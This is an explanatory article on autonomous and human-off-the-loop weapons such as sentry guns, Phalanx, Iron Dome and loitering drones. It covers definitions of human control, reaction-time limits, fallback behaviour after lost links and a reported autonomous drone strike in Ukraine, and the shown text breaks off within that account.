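# Human-off-the-loop systems: machines that act when people are overwhelmed or unreachable

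## What does it mean for a human to be off the loop?

A human-off-the-loop system is a machine that, once switched on, takes serious action while no person can in practice approve or stop it. Most are weapons and belong to a wider class, autonomous weapon systems, which can pick out and attack targets by themselves once activated. Autonomous weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly of the Pentagon, point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that the United States fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun, in the 1980s. Both can detect and fire at an incoming threat faster than any human.

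The "loop" is the cycle from seeing something to acting on it. In one common version, the steps are observe, orient, decide and act. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes measuring a machine's autonomy by how much it depends on people during those steps.

A person is *off the loop* if the system, once activated, selects targets and uses force against them, and nobody can, in practice, approve or stop what it does. Many writers call this "out of the loop". By contrast, a person is *in the loop* if the system cannot use force until that person approves the particular action, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it in time.

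### One gun in three modes

Samsung's SGR-1 is a sentry gun that covers a strip of ground behind a fence. As Firlej and Taeihagh describe it, motion detectors find the targets automatically but the trigger is not automatic, so the gun has a human in the loop. If it detects movement at two in the morning, it turns, tracks the figure and sounds an alarm in the guardroom. It fires only if a soldier looks at the camera picture and approves, so it does not fire if the soldier has fallen asleep.

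Now suppose an engineer changes one setting so that the gun fires after a short delay unless the soldier presses a stop button. The soldier is now on the loop. He may look at the picture and decide as before, but if he is asleep, the gun will shoot the figure on the strip.

In the off-the-loop mode, nobody is in the guardroom, the cable to it has failed, or the delay is too short for anyone to intervene. The last person to make a choice about the gun was the officer who turned it on that evening. The sensors, the software and even the stop button can be the same as in the on-the-loop mode, since the two modes need only differ in whether anyone can stop the gun in time.

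### When a stop button counts

*Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on AI in war, classes a sentry gun as off the loop even though an officer who can turn it on can usually turn it off again. It puts the Navy's Phalanx, a close-in ship's gun, and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence in the same class, because a person's ability to monitor and react falls so far short of the machine's. The entry also calls the difference between on the loop and off the loop one of degree. If that is right, we can't classify a weapon by its name alone. A soldier with a clear picture and ten seconds to decide can supervise the gun, but with only half a second the same soldier has no time to use the switch.

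The soldier has to notice the problem, understand it and press the button before the harm happens:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(press) < t(harm)

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which human oversight fails, including late notification, too little time to react, outputs the person cannot make sense of, fatigue, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgment. It also cites four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene effectively, and want to achieve the purpose of the oversight. Of these, a stop button can provide at most the power to intervene.

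Whether the soldier is off the loop depends as much on how many figures appear as on speed. Suppose twelve figures appear on the strip at once, the gun will open fire on all of them after twenty seconds, and the soldier needs five seconds to judge each one. He can judge only four in that time, so he is on the loop for those four and off it for the other eight, even though nobody has changed the gun's settings.

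US policy defines one category of weapon partly by whether people can intervene in time. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) describes an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This wording allows some damage, so a soldier who halts a malfunctioning gun after its first burst may satisfy it, even if that burst hit someone. The definition also concerns the weapon's design, so the weapon keeps its label even on a night when the soldier faces twelve figures at once. The label matters because some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the senior approval that other autonomous weapons need.

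A human can be off the loop for different reasons that look identical to someone facing the gun. The designer may have provided no way to intervene, events may move too fast for a soldier to use a working stop button, or a soldier with enough time and good judgment may have lost the connection to the gun. A longer firing delay could put the overwhelmed soldier back on the loop, and a better radio could do the same for the unreachable one, but neither would help with a gun that has no stop button. Leaving out the button is also a choice that others can see and dispute before anyone uses the gun, whereas a gun whose operator is overwhelmed or unreachable may still be listed as supervised in its paperwork.

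### Where the human decisions go

People make many decisions about an off-the-loop gun before it fires. They decide what it treats as a target (anything that moves, anything of human size, or only vehicles), the arc it covers, the hours it runs and the number of times it may fire. These restrictions are called *pre-set limits*. Someone then chooses to activate the gun at a particular time and place.

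Horowitz and Kahn describe the use of a weapon as the last stage of a longer sequence. Leaders first decide to start a military operation, commanders and staff then work out what to attack, and finally operators use particular weapons against particular targets. In this account, an off-the-loop weapon removes people from the final part of that last stage.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish *direct* control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from *indirect* control, which is the trust one can have in how the machine performs. They quote a US delegation to United Nations talks, which argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any, and that people can put their judgment into practice through automation. The first point seems right, so an in-the-loop weapon shouldn't be assumed to be well controlled. The second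 needs more care, because a pre-set limit applies one person's judgment to a whole class of future cases that the person hasn't seen. An officer who permits fire at anything moving on a fenced strip of land between ten at night and five in the morning is predicting that only attackers will be there. If a farmer follows a stray goat through the fence at two, the prediction was wrong, and in the off-the-loop mode nobody is in a position to notice. With tighter limits, less depends on the prediction being right.

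The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If no operator is available to give that input, the weapon must break off.

### The dispute over "select and engage"

The US Department of Defense directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to a former official writing in War on the Rocks, whose Pentagon office later rewrote the directive, it was the first policy of its kind in the world, and readers misunderstood it. Advocacy groups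 seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought the directive banned them.

The US definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems with a human on the loop as well as those with a human off it. It excludes semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The US boundary therefore falls between in-the-loop and on-the-loop systems. *Warfare* uses "semi-autonomous" for on-the-loop systems, so a supervised sentry gun is semi-autonomous in that text but autonomous under the US definition.

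Much of the trouble comes from the word "select". Heather Roff, then a research scientist at Arizona State University, asked the Future of Life Institute, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The sentry gun's motion sensor detects, so if detecting counts as selecting, the gun selects its targets even when a soldier approves every shot. The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, but "identifying" raises the same question. In its account of Iron Dome, *Warfare* treats picking out an object by radar as selection, and deciding whether the object is a viable target as engagement. Most soldiers would call that decision selection and use "engagement" only for the firing.

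The term "specific target group" is also imprecise. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the drones hunt for single tanks in the area. Tan finds the directive unclear on whether the drones are still attacking what a human selected, which determines whether the swarm counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous. A weapon's legal category can therefore change in flight because the enemy has moved.

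How people use a weapon can also affect how it is classified. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* similarly criticizes the US definitions because guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells fit several of them, depending on the mode they run in. But an article in Just Security argues that some stricter proposals, which set minimum standards of human control, would rule out homing munitions that every major military already uses and nobody currently objects to.

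Other governments have defined autonomy differently. In 2011 the British defence ministry described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* interprets as close to requiring self-awareness. No sentry gun would meet that standard in any mode. A Swiss proposal, quoted in DIIS's *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, covers weapons that partly or fully replace a human in tasks governed by the law of war, notably in targeting. This definition arguably includes the sentry gun in all three modes, since it finds the targets even when a human is in the loop.

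Horowitz and Kahn would drop the yes-or-no question and ask how autonomous a weapon is. Their question is better for understanding a weapon but less helpful to someone writing a prohibition, who needs a threshold. The US wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, as Senator Ruben Gallego noted in a letter of concern to the defense secretary (Gallego, 2026).

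### Human involvement as a computation

Chiodo and colleagues try to be more exact than the loop terms by borrowing the *oracle machine* from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute in principle. An oracle machine is a computing machine T that can, at certain steps, write a question on a special tape and have an answer replace it at once. The answers come from a function f outside the machine. In their model, f is the human, T is the design of the system, and T^f is what the two compute together.

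A question to the human matters only if the answer can change the result. A query is *real* if the computation forks at that point and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. The human can also write an emergency-stop symbol, which halts the machine with no output, but this option does not make a query real. We can classify designs by how many real queries they make. The right-hand column applies this classification to the sentry gun.

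| Queries to the human | Name | In mathematical terms | Sentry gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no way to intervene | Human out of the loop | The human plays no part | The gun runs alone |
| Some, but none real | Trivial monitoring | T defines a total function that does not depend on f | The soldier can only let it proceed or halt it |
| Exactly one real query, whose answer is the output | Endpoint action | Many-one reduction to f | The soldier picks one target from several |
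| More than one, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand | Involved interaction | Turing reduction to f | The soldier asks for another camera view, has the gun broadcast a warning, then chooses |

The paper's example of trivial monitoring is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. By that standard, a sentry gun that needs a soldier's approval for each shot also counts as trivial monitoring, as does one that fires unless he stops it. The model captures a real weakness of approval by button, since the soldier has a say in whether the gun fires but not in what it proposes. But because the model treats the human as an oracle who is always awake and answers instantly, it misses how the two guns differ when the soldier is asleep, when the first holds its fire and the second shoots.

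Chiodo and colleagues define off-the-loop systems as machines that never query a human and that no human can interrupt, and then set them aside. Their definition fits a gun with no stop button. A gun supervised by an overwhelmed soldier, or one whose line to the guardroom is dead, still formally counts as trivial monitoring. They cover slow reactions and late warnings separately in their list of failures, which may be the more useful half of the paper for weapons.

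### Too fast, cut off or dead

A soldier can be awake and connected but too slow to judge an attack before it is over. He can also be unreachable because jamming, distance or terrain has cut him off. The former official in War on the Rocks gives this as a reason for wanting AI-enabled weapons, since electronic warfare in Ukraine has shown how easily an enemy can disrupt remotely piloted ones. Or the soldier may be dead, and so may everyone with the authority to replace him. A machine that has lost contact can reasonably circle, or go home and wait for instructions, because the link may come back. If the people who would give the instructions are dead, waiting achieves nothing, and anyone who wants the machine to act after that point has to arrange it while they are alive.

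## Why automate defence against attacks too fast for people?

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon, and a missile flying a few metres above the waves stays below it until late in its flight. The distance at which the missile first comes into view depends on the height of both the radar and the missile. In kilometres, with the heights in metres, it is about

d ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

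If a radar is 16 metres above the water and a missile flies at 4 metres, the square roots of the heights are 4 and 2, so the missile comes into view about 25 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, slightly slower than sound, reaches the ship 82 seconds later. One travelling at 900 metres a second takes 27 seconds.

Suppose that several missiles appear together and an operator needs ten seconds to examine each one and approve a shot. One operator can handle eight of the slower missiles or two of the faster ones. These numbers are too high, because the radar also needs time to establish a track and the defending missile or shell needs time to reach its target. If those steps take twenty seconds, the operator has time for six of the slower missiles and none of the faster ones.

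Using a taller mast to quadruple the radar's height to 64 metres extends its view only to 41 kilometres, which adds 55 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 18 against the faster one. A radar aircraft can see much farther, if one is in the air nearby. A second operator could double the number of shots approved, but neither operator would have more time to judge each missile.

Speed and numbers are separate reasons to automate. A single fast missile can arrive before anyone has assessed it. In a *saturation attack*, more weapons arrive than the defenders can handle one by one, which can overwhelm people even if each weapon is slow.

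The US military began automating its air defences after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, according to former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Anti-ship missiles made the need for automation more urgent. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes a panic among the world's navies, whose defences had concentrated on piloted aircraft. By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air defences, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017).

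### The Phalanx gun, step by step

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled, 20-millimetre gun with its own radars. Kunstmann's US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that it can defend a ship alone or coordinate with the ship's other defences. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself, and check whether it has destroyed it.

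NavWeaps describes the sequence in automatic mode. A search radar turning ninety times a minute picks up a target about ten nautical miles away, and the computer begins to track it. The computer then checks that the target is approaching, can manoeuvre into the ship, and has a speed between a set minimum and maximum. At five miles a second radar locks on, and at about two miles the gun opens fire at up to 75 rounds a second. The second radar tracks both the rounds and the target, and the computer adjusts the aim to bring them together. The gun stops firing when the target vanishes from the radar, or abruptly changes speed and direction as its airframe breaks up, and then moves to the next target. The computer can process up to six targets at a time.

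The table adds the time left before impact for the two missiles in the illustration.

| Stage | Distance | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | – | – | – | Switch the gun on, choose its mode, adjust the speed limits |
| Search radar finds the target | 10 nautical miles | 62 s | 21 s | Watch the track, override the gun |
| Second radar locks on | 5 nautical miles | 31 s | 10 s | Override the gun |
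| Gun opens fire | 2 nautical miles | 12 s | 4 s | Stop the gun |

Some published figures for the radars' ranges are half these or less, which would leave even less time.

In manual mode, the computer does the same work but only recommends firing, and the operator fires. SIPRI assumes that guns of this kind normally run with a human on the loop, although it found little public information about the rules crews follow.

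Between lock-on and the first shot, the operator has about 19 seconds against the slower missile and 6 against the faster one. If he needs ten seconds to judge a target, he is on the loop for the slower missile but off it for the faster one. He may also have little information beyond the radar data the computer has already used. If he stops the gun and the target is a missile, it may hit the ship, so he has a strong reason to let the gun fire. Keeping the gun on standby is also dangerous. USS Stark's gun was on standby in 1987 when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

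Even when automated, the gun can run out of ammunition if an attack is large enough. A full magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire at the highest rate.

### What people still do in other defences

Israel's Iron Dome has a limited number of interceptors, the missiles it fires at incoming rockets. Each battery has three or four launchers, each holding up to twenty interceptors, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. To save interceptors, the battery's computer calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. If a rocket threatens a protected area, the computer compares more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, and proposes the best one to the operator.

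An Iron Dome operator named Elisha told Israel Today that soldiers must decide "in a flash" which rockets to take down. The outlet reports that a soldier always makes the final decision and presses the firing switch, and Ynetnews also describes soldiers approving launches with only seconds to decide. These accounts put a human in the loop, but *Warfare* classes Iron Dome as off the loop, and SIPRI finds that the choice of mode depends on the threat and the circumstances. The soldiers' accounts are better evidence of ordinary practice, but they don't show whether crews change modes during the heaviest barrages.

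The soldier's approval may also add little. People in Israel have between 15 and about 90 seconds to reach shelter, according to DW. A soldier who spent ten seconds on each rocket could approve one to nine launches in that time. He would have little chance to check the predicted landing point, so he would mostly be deciding whether to trust it.

Operators of the Arrow system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, often from Yemen or Iran, have more time to decide. In Ynetnews' *'There are nights we'll never forget'*, one officer decides when, where and how to intercept. Ballistic missiles are much faster than the cruise missiles in the illustration, but they take minutes to arrive because they come from thousands of kilometres away. The time available for a decision depends on the interval between detection and impact, which can be long even for a very fast weapon.

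Aegis is the combat system that connects the radars and weapons of US destroyers and cruisers. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, operators normally choose a weapon and the computer works out when to fire it and where it should meet the target. Aegis can also fire automatically. Work describes the automatic modes of Aegis and the Patriot missile system as a way to cope with raids that would overwhelm operators. Crews can quickly take back control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. SIPRI reports that crews use Aegis's fully automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. They mainly decide when to turn it on and which pre-set rules, known as doctrine, it will follow. They can still step in once it is on, but human supervision did not prevent fatal mistakes with either Aegis or Patriot.

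Vehicle protection systems leave people the least time. A sensor on a tank detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile, and the system fires a small rocket or a blast of shot to destroy it. SIPRI examined 17 models and found that all could do all of this without a person. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one fired from within 10 metres. A person needs about 250 milliseconds just to press a button in response to an expected signal.

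The tank's crew can shut the system down but can't stop a particular shot, so by the definition used here they are off the loop for every engagement, even though they are inside the vehicle. They can decide when to switch the system on, and judge whether anyone outside is close enough for the blast to hurt them. The United States pioneered these systems but had never formally fielded one when SIPRI wrote in 2017, and the danger to civilians and friendly troops was among its concerns. Israel reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when its tanks had the Trophy system, than in Lebanon in 2006. The two wars differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence of how well Trophy works. Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in Gaza.

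### USS Gravely in the Red Sea

At about 11:30 pm on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, reported no injuries or damage. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Navy Times, 2024) reports that a senior defence official later confirmed the ship had used its Phalanx.

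US destroyers had previously intercepted Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, and this was the first time in the campaign that a destroyer had needed its close-in gun, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. Houthi cruise missiles fly at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or 306 metres a second, according to Tollast (2024) in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*. At that speed, a missile is about 48 seconds from impact at eight nautical miles and about six seconds at one.

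The official would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not destroyed the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Navy Times that the missile may have been flying low, in which case the crew might not have seen it until it was well inside the range of their larger missiles. His explanation is a guess, though it fits the horizon calculation.

None of these accounts specifies which mode the gun was in. If it opened fire at about two miles, as NavWeaps describes, the missile was then twelve seconds away, and an alert sailor in manual mode could have pressed the button in time. The incident is good evidence that a ship needs a fast last defence, but it doesn't prove that the gun had to fire without approval. It is poor evidence about saturation because Gravely faced a single missile. Navy destroyers had mostly dealt with one or two targets at a time, and van Tol thought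 it was still unclear how crews would manage against coordinated salvos.

### Slow drones in large numbers

In 2025 Russia repeatedly launched hundreds of attack drones at Ukraine in a single night. Many of these drones fly at about 50 metres a second. If one came into view at 25 kilometres, as in the first illustration, an operator would have more than eight minutes, enough for 49 approvals at ten seconds each. But if 200 arrived together, a lone operator would have to make a decision every two and a half seconds.

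Extra staff would solve much of this problem. Five operators could deal with 200 drones at ten seconds each, or one operator could approve shots at a whole formation at once. Speed is barely a reason to remove people when a drone is slow and the defenders see it early. The remaining reasons are the number of drones and the cost of keeping enough trained operators awake every night. Speed matters more if the defenders see the drone late. A small drone first detected two kilometres away and flying at 20 metres a second leaves 100 seconds, enough time for one operator to make ten approvals.

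Ammunition is again a limit. According to the U.S. Navy, the Phalanx fires more slowly at drones and small boats, and a full magazine then lasts 31 seconds. If each drone took two seconds of firing, the gun would be empty after fifteen. Destroyers also carry a limited number of missiles, and Navy Times reported doubts about how long the ships could keep up almost daily interceptions.

US counter-drone policy has concentrated on getting weapons to commanders sooner. In 2025 the Pentagon created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to coordinate the purchase and use of counter-drone equipment. The task force has since issued a guide meant to give military units and other agencies the same basic technical and tactical knowledge (U.S. Department of War, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Publishes Counter-UAS Reference Guide*, 2026). In a memorandum of 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth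 required officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

As Vincent describes it, the memorandum speeds up human approval but does not authorise any weapon to fire without it. It could still affect how people use automatic modes. An officer who hesitates because an airliner is nearby now creates a record of the delay, and so has a reason to approve.

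### Near airports and over cities

PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from a Dutch peace organisation critical of autonomous weapons, acknowledges that automatic missile defences have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. The usual reasons are that these defences attack objects instead of people, cover a small area, run for a short time and look for a pattern of speed and movement that few other things share. Their surroundings also reduce concern. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), from an international campaign, observes that early autonomous targeting mostly concerned objects at sea and in the air, which are generally less complex places than land.

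When drones fly near civilian aircraft, the clear signature is the first thing lost. Suppose a gun with the same three tests as the Phalanx guards a port beside an airport. Against missiles, the crew can set the minimum speed at 150 metres a second, so an airliner landing at 70 metres a second is too slow to count as a target. To target a drone flying at 50 metres a second, the crew must lower the minimum below 50, and the airliner then passes the speed test. If its approach takes it towards the gun, it may also pass the other two.

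The Phalanx cannot recognise the identification signal that friendly aircraft transmit. According to SIPRI, crews of air-defence systems generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft so that the system attacks only where it is safe. But a rescue helicopter or a diverted airliner may not be on any of those paths. Newer versions of the Phalanx have cameras, which can help the crew identify an aircraft if someone has time to look at the picture.

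The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a video in which a Phalanx tracks a passing Boeing 737, possibly a Navy patrol aircraft, while sailors laugh and tell it "no". The War Zone saw no real danger, since the gun also has manual and semi-automatic modes that require a person's approval to fire. In fully automatic mode, only the tests and pre-set limits would have protected the aircraft.

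It is also hard to tell why someone is flying a small drone, whereas a sea-skimming missile heading for a warship is clearly an attack. A drone over a military base may belong to a foreign intelligence service or to a teenager, and both may have bought the same model.

Automated fire can still endanger people when the intended target is an object. A drone has nobody on board, but a mistaken shot at a helicopter can kill everyone in it. Even a correct shot drops wreckage, and perhaps a live warhead, on whoever is below. Jamming a drone's radio link is less dangerous than firing a gun at it, and a mistake may destroy only a hobbyist's drone. Automating a jammer is therefore easier to justify, although a jammed drone can also fall on someone.

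The area at risk is larger than the area the gun defends. According to NavWeaps, one type of Phalanx round is effective to about 1.5 kilometres but can travel 5.5. Rounds that miss at sea fall into the water, but over a city they would fall on streets and roofs. The US Army's land version, first sent to Iraq in 2005, fires rounds that destroy themselves in the air to protect people below. SIPRI notes that this version engages only incoming projectiles, whereas the naval gun can also attack boats, apparently because mistakes are more dangerous on land. Iron Dome's software also accounts for no-fire zones and possible collateral damage. Even with these precautions, the drone itself could land on a house. Shooting it down may still be right if it was heading for a hospital, but that depends on who is underneath, which is not part of the three Phalanx tests.

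Keeping the running time short is also difficult. A ship's crew can switch to automatic mode for the few minutes of a missile raid. Vincent reports that drone flights over US bases have reportedly included coordinated swarms that stay in the air for long periods, and these flights come without the warning that a war provides. If a gun stays in automatic mode every night for a month, its pre-set limits have to work for everything that flies past in that time. Stop Killer Robots raises the same concern about weapons that operate for longer, over larger areas and against more changeable targets.

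Some critics object even to the defences that most people accept. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogue 28 air-defence systems and argue that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". In their view, decades of this practice have lowered the standard of human control that governments consider appropriate. They want the law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation and can question the machine's choice in each case. No tank crew could do this in the milliseconds before a protection system fires, so a strict version of the rule would ban a device designed to destroy rockets in flight. The proposal is more persuasive for drones over a city, where operators often have minutes and a mistake harms people who never chose to be near the weapon.

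In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021), defence contractors writing for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, warn that automation can be "brittle", failing without warning. They prefer a human in the loop to a human on it, except when almost no time is left. By that reasoning, a crew defending a city against a drone eight minutes away should approve each shot, while a ship's crew with six seconds until impact can let the gun fire automatically.

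## What does a weapon do when it loses contact with its operator?

A remotely piloted drone needs a two-way link to send video to its operator and receive steering commands and the order to attack. Most drones that lose this link fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

An enemy can break the link with a jammer, which drowns out the operator's signal with noise. A jammer near the target has an advantage because radio power falls with the square of distance. If the operator is ten kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is one kilometre away, the noise reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than the commands.

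The range of a drone's radio link also depends on the drone's height. The horizon formula for a ship's radar works roughly for radios too. It gives a drone flying at 100 metres a clear path to an operator's antenna 4 metres above flat ground from up to about 49 kilometres away. When the drone descends to 4 metres, the limit drops to about 16 kilometres, and hills or buildings can cut it much further. A drone is therefore likely to lose its link as it dives, when the operator most needs the picture.

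Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, but the cable can snap and it limits the drone's range. For other drones, someone has to choose a *fallback behaviour* before launch, which is what the drone will do when no instruction reaches it.

### Five fallback behaviours

Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack a particular tank, and the drone loses its link to the operator on the way. The designers could have programmed the drone to do any of the following.

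| Fallback | What the drone does | Who chose the target | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Crashes or destroys itself | Nobody, as there is no attack | It falls on someone |
| Return | Flies back towards its crew | Nobody, as there is no attack | The enemy follows it, or its battery runs out |
| Wait | Circles until the link comes back | The operator, if the link comes back | The enemy shoots it down |
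| Continue | Attacks the tank the operator marked | The operator | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Choose | Looks for something that fits a description, and attacks it | The machine | It attacks the wrong thing |

A drone that waits will need another fallback when its battery runs low. Only the last behaviour in the table takes the human off the loop for target selection. If the drone continues to the marked tank, a person has still looked at that tank and decided to destroy it. US policy makes the same distinction for semi-autonomous weapons, which must not select and attack new targets on their own after losing communications.

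The operator's decision can become outdated, however. At 20 metres a second, a drone that loses its link 200 metres from the tank hits it ten seconds after the operator last saw it. If the link fails 20 kilometres away, the gap is nearly seventeen minutes. By then, an ambulance may have stopped beside the tank, or the crew may have surrendered. The tank may also have moved, so that the drone has to find it again. If two similar tanks are now in view, software meant to continue to a chosen target in effect chooses one itself, much like the swarm in Tan's example.

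Observers may struggle to tell which behaviour a weapon used. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* quotes an operator of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, who can switch on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. The drone then continues to a target a person chose. The manufacturer credits Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such a strike doubted that software had guided the last part of the flight, because the manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot.

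### The Harpy

Weapons could select targets without a link to their operators long before the war in Ukraine. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect to find one. It circles there until it detects a transmission that matches a list loaded before launch, then dives on the source. The crew may know nothing about the particular radar it hits, including whether that radar was there at launch. If the radar switches off in time, the Harpy can reportedly break off its dive and resume circling.

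The Harpy is designed to attack without an operator's approval, so a lost link makes no difference to it. It has still caused less alarm than newer drones, partly because its pre-set list of signals tightly limits the type of target, and very little else transmits like an air-defence radar. But a radio signal carries no information about what is next to the antenna, so a Harpy would dive on a radar beside a school just as it would on one in an empty field. The same company's later Harop has a camera and lets an operator watch, approve or call off the attack, which requires a link.

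### How sure should the machine be?

Suppose a drone has lost its link and its software has found something that resembles a target. Let p be the probability that the target is right, C_wrong the cost of a wrong strike, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real target alone. A strike has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Striking is therefore the cheaper option only if

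p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

For a drone looking for a supply truck in a town, a wrong strike might be nine times as bad as a missed target. The drone should then hold fire unless the target is more than 90 per cent likely to be the right one. For a ship's gun tracking a possible missile over empty sea, a missed target might be nine times as bad as a wrong strike, which would lower the threshold to 10 per cent.

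The probability p that a flagged vehicle is a tank depends on the place as much as on the software. Suppose a program flags 95 per cent of real tanks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles. If 20 of 400 vehicles are tanks, it flags 19 tanks and 19 other vehicles, so p is only 0.5. The drone should then hold fire if its threshold is 0.9 and strike if its threshold is 0.1. If 200 of the 400 are tanks, the same program flags 190 tanks and 10 other vehicles, and p rises to 0.95. Whoever chooses the search area therefore strongly influences how reliable an identification is, without seeing any of the vehicles.

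The rule compares striking now with never striking. A drone that can circle for a while has the better option of waiting, because the link may come back. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that it comes back in time and that the operator then decides correctly. If the penalty is 1 for striking a false target and 9 for holding fire from a real one, waiting lowers the second penalty to an average of 3 and raises the threshold for striking from 0.1 to 0.25.

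Setting a fixed confidence level above which a weapon fires implies a judgment about how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed target, even if nobody wrote that judgment down. A level of 0.8 implies that a wrong strike is four times as bad. This holds only if the software's confidence score matches how often it is right, and a score that was accurate on test images may not be over a smoky battlefield.

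This formula can expose a designer's assumptions, but it can't settle whether an attack that nobody observes is legal. If a commander greatly fears missing a target, the formula could set a threshold of 0.1, and almost nine in ten of the approved strikes could hit the wrong thing. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Those duties apply however serious the consequences of missing a target. Even an attack on the right target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The formula also lets the attacker decide how much other people's lives count.

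### The test near Bakhmut

The best-known claim that drones have killed people they selected themselves comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur who owns a Ukrainian drone company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, he made it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in June 2026, and New Scientist reported it. He was describing a test that took place in 2024. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher at a Cambridge University forum, places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of that year.

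Ten quadcopters took part in the attack. Smith writes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the crew launched them towards the battlefield, then switched them to an onboard AI mode that searched for targets inside a defined area and attacked them. Kokhanovskyy called it "Terminator Mode". He told New Scientist, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, that there was no video or connection of any kind after the switch, and "everything it sees will be killed." Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that two Russian soldiers were killed. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, a report for the Swiss site Watson, adds a destroyed truck.

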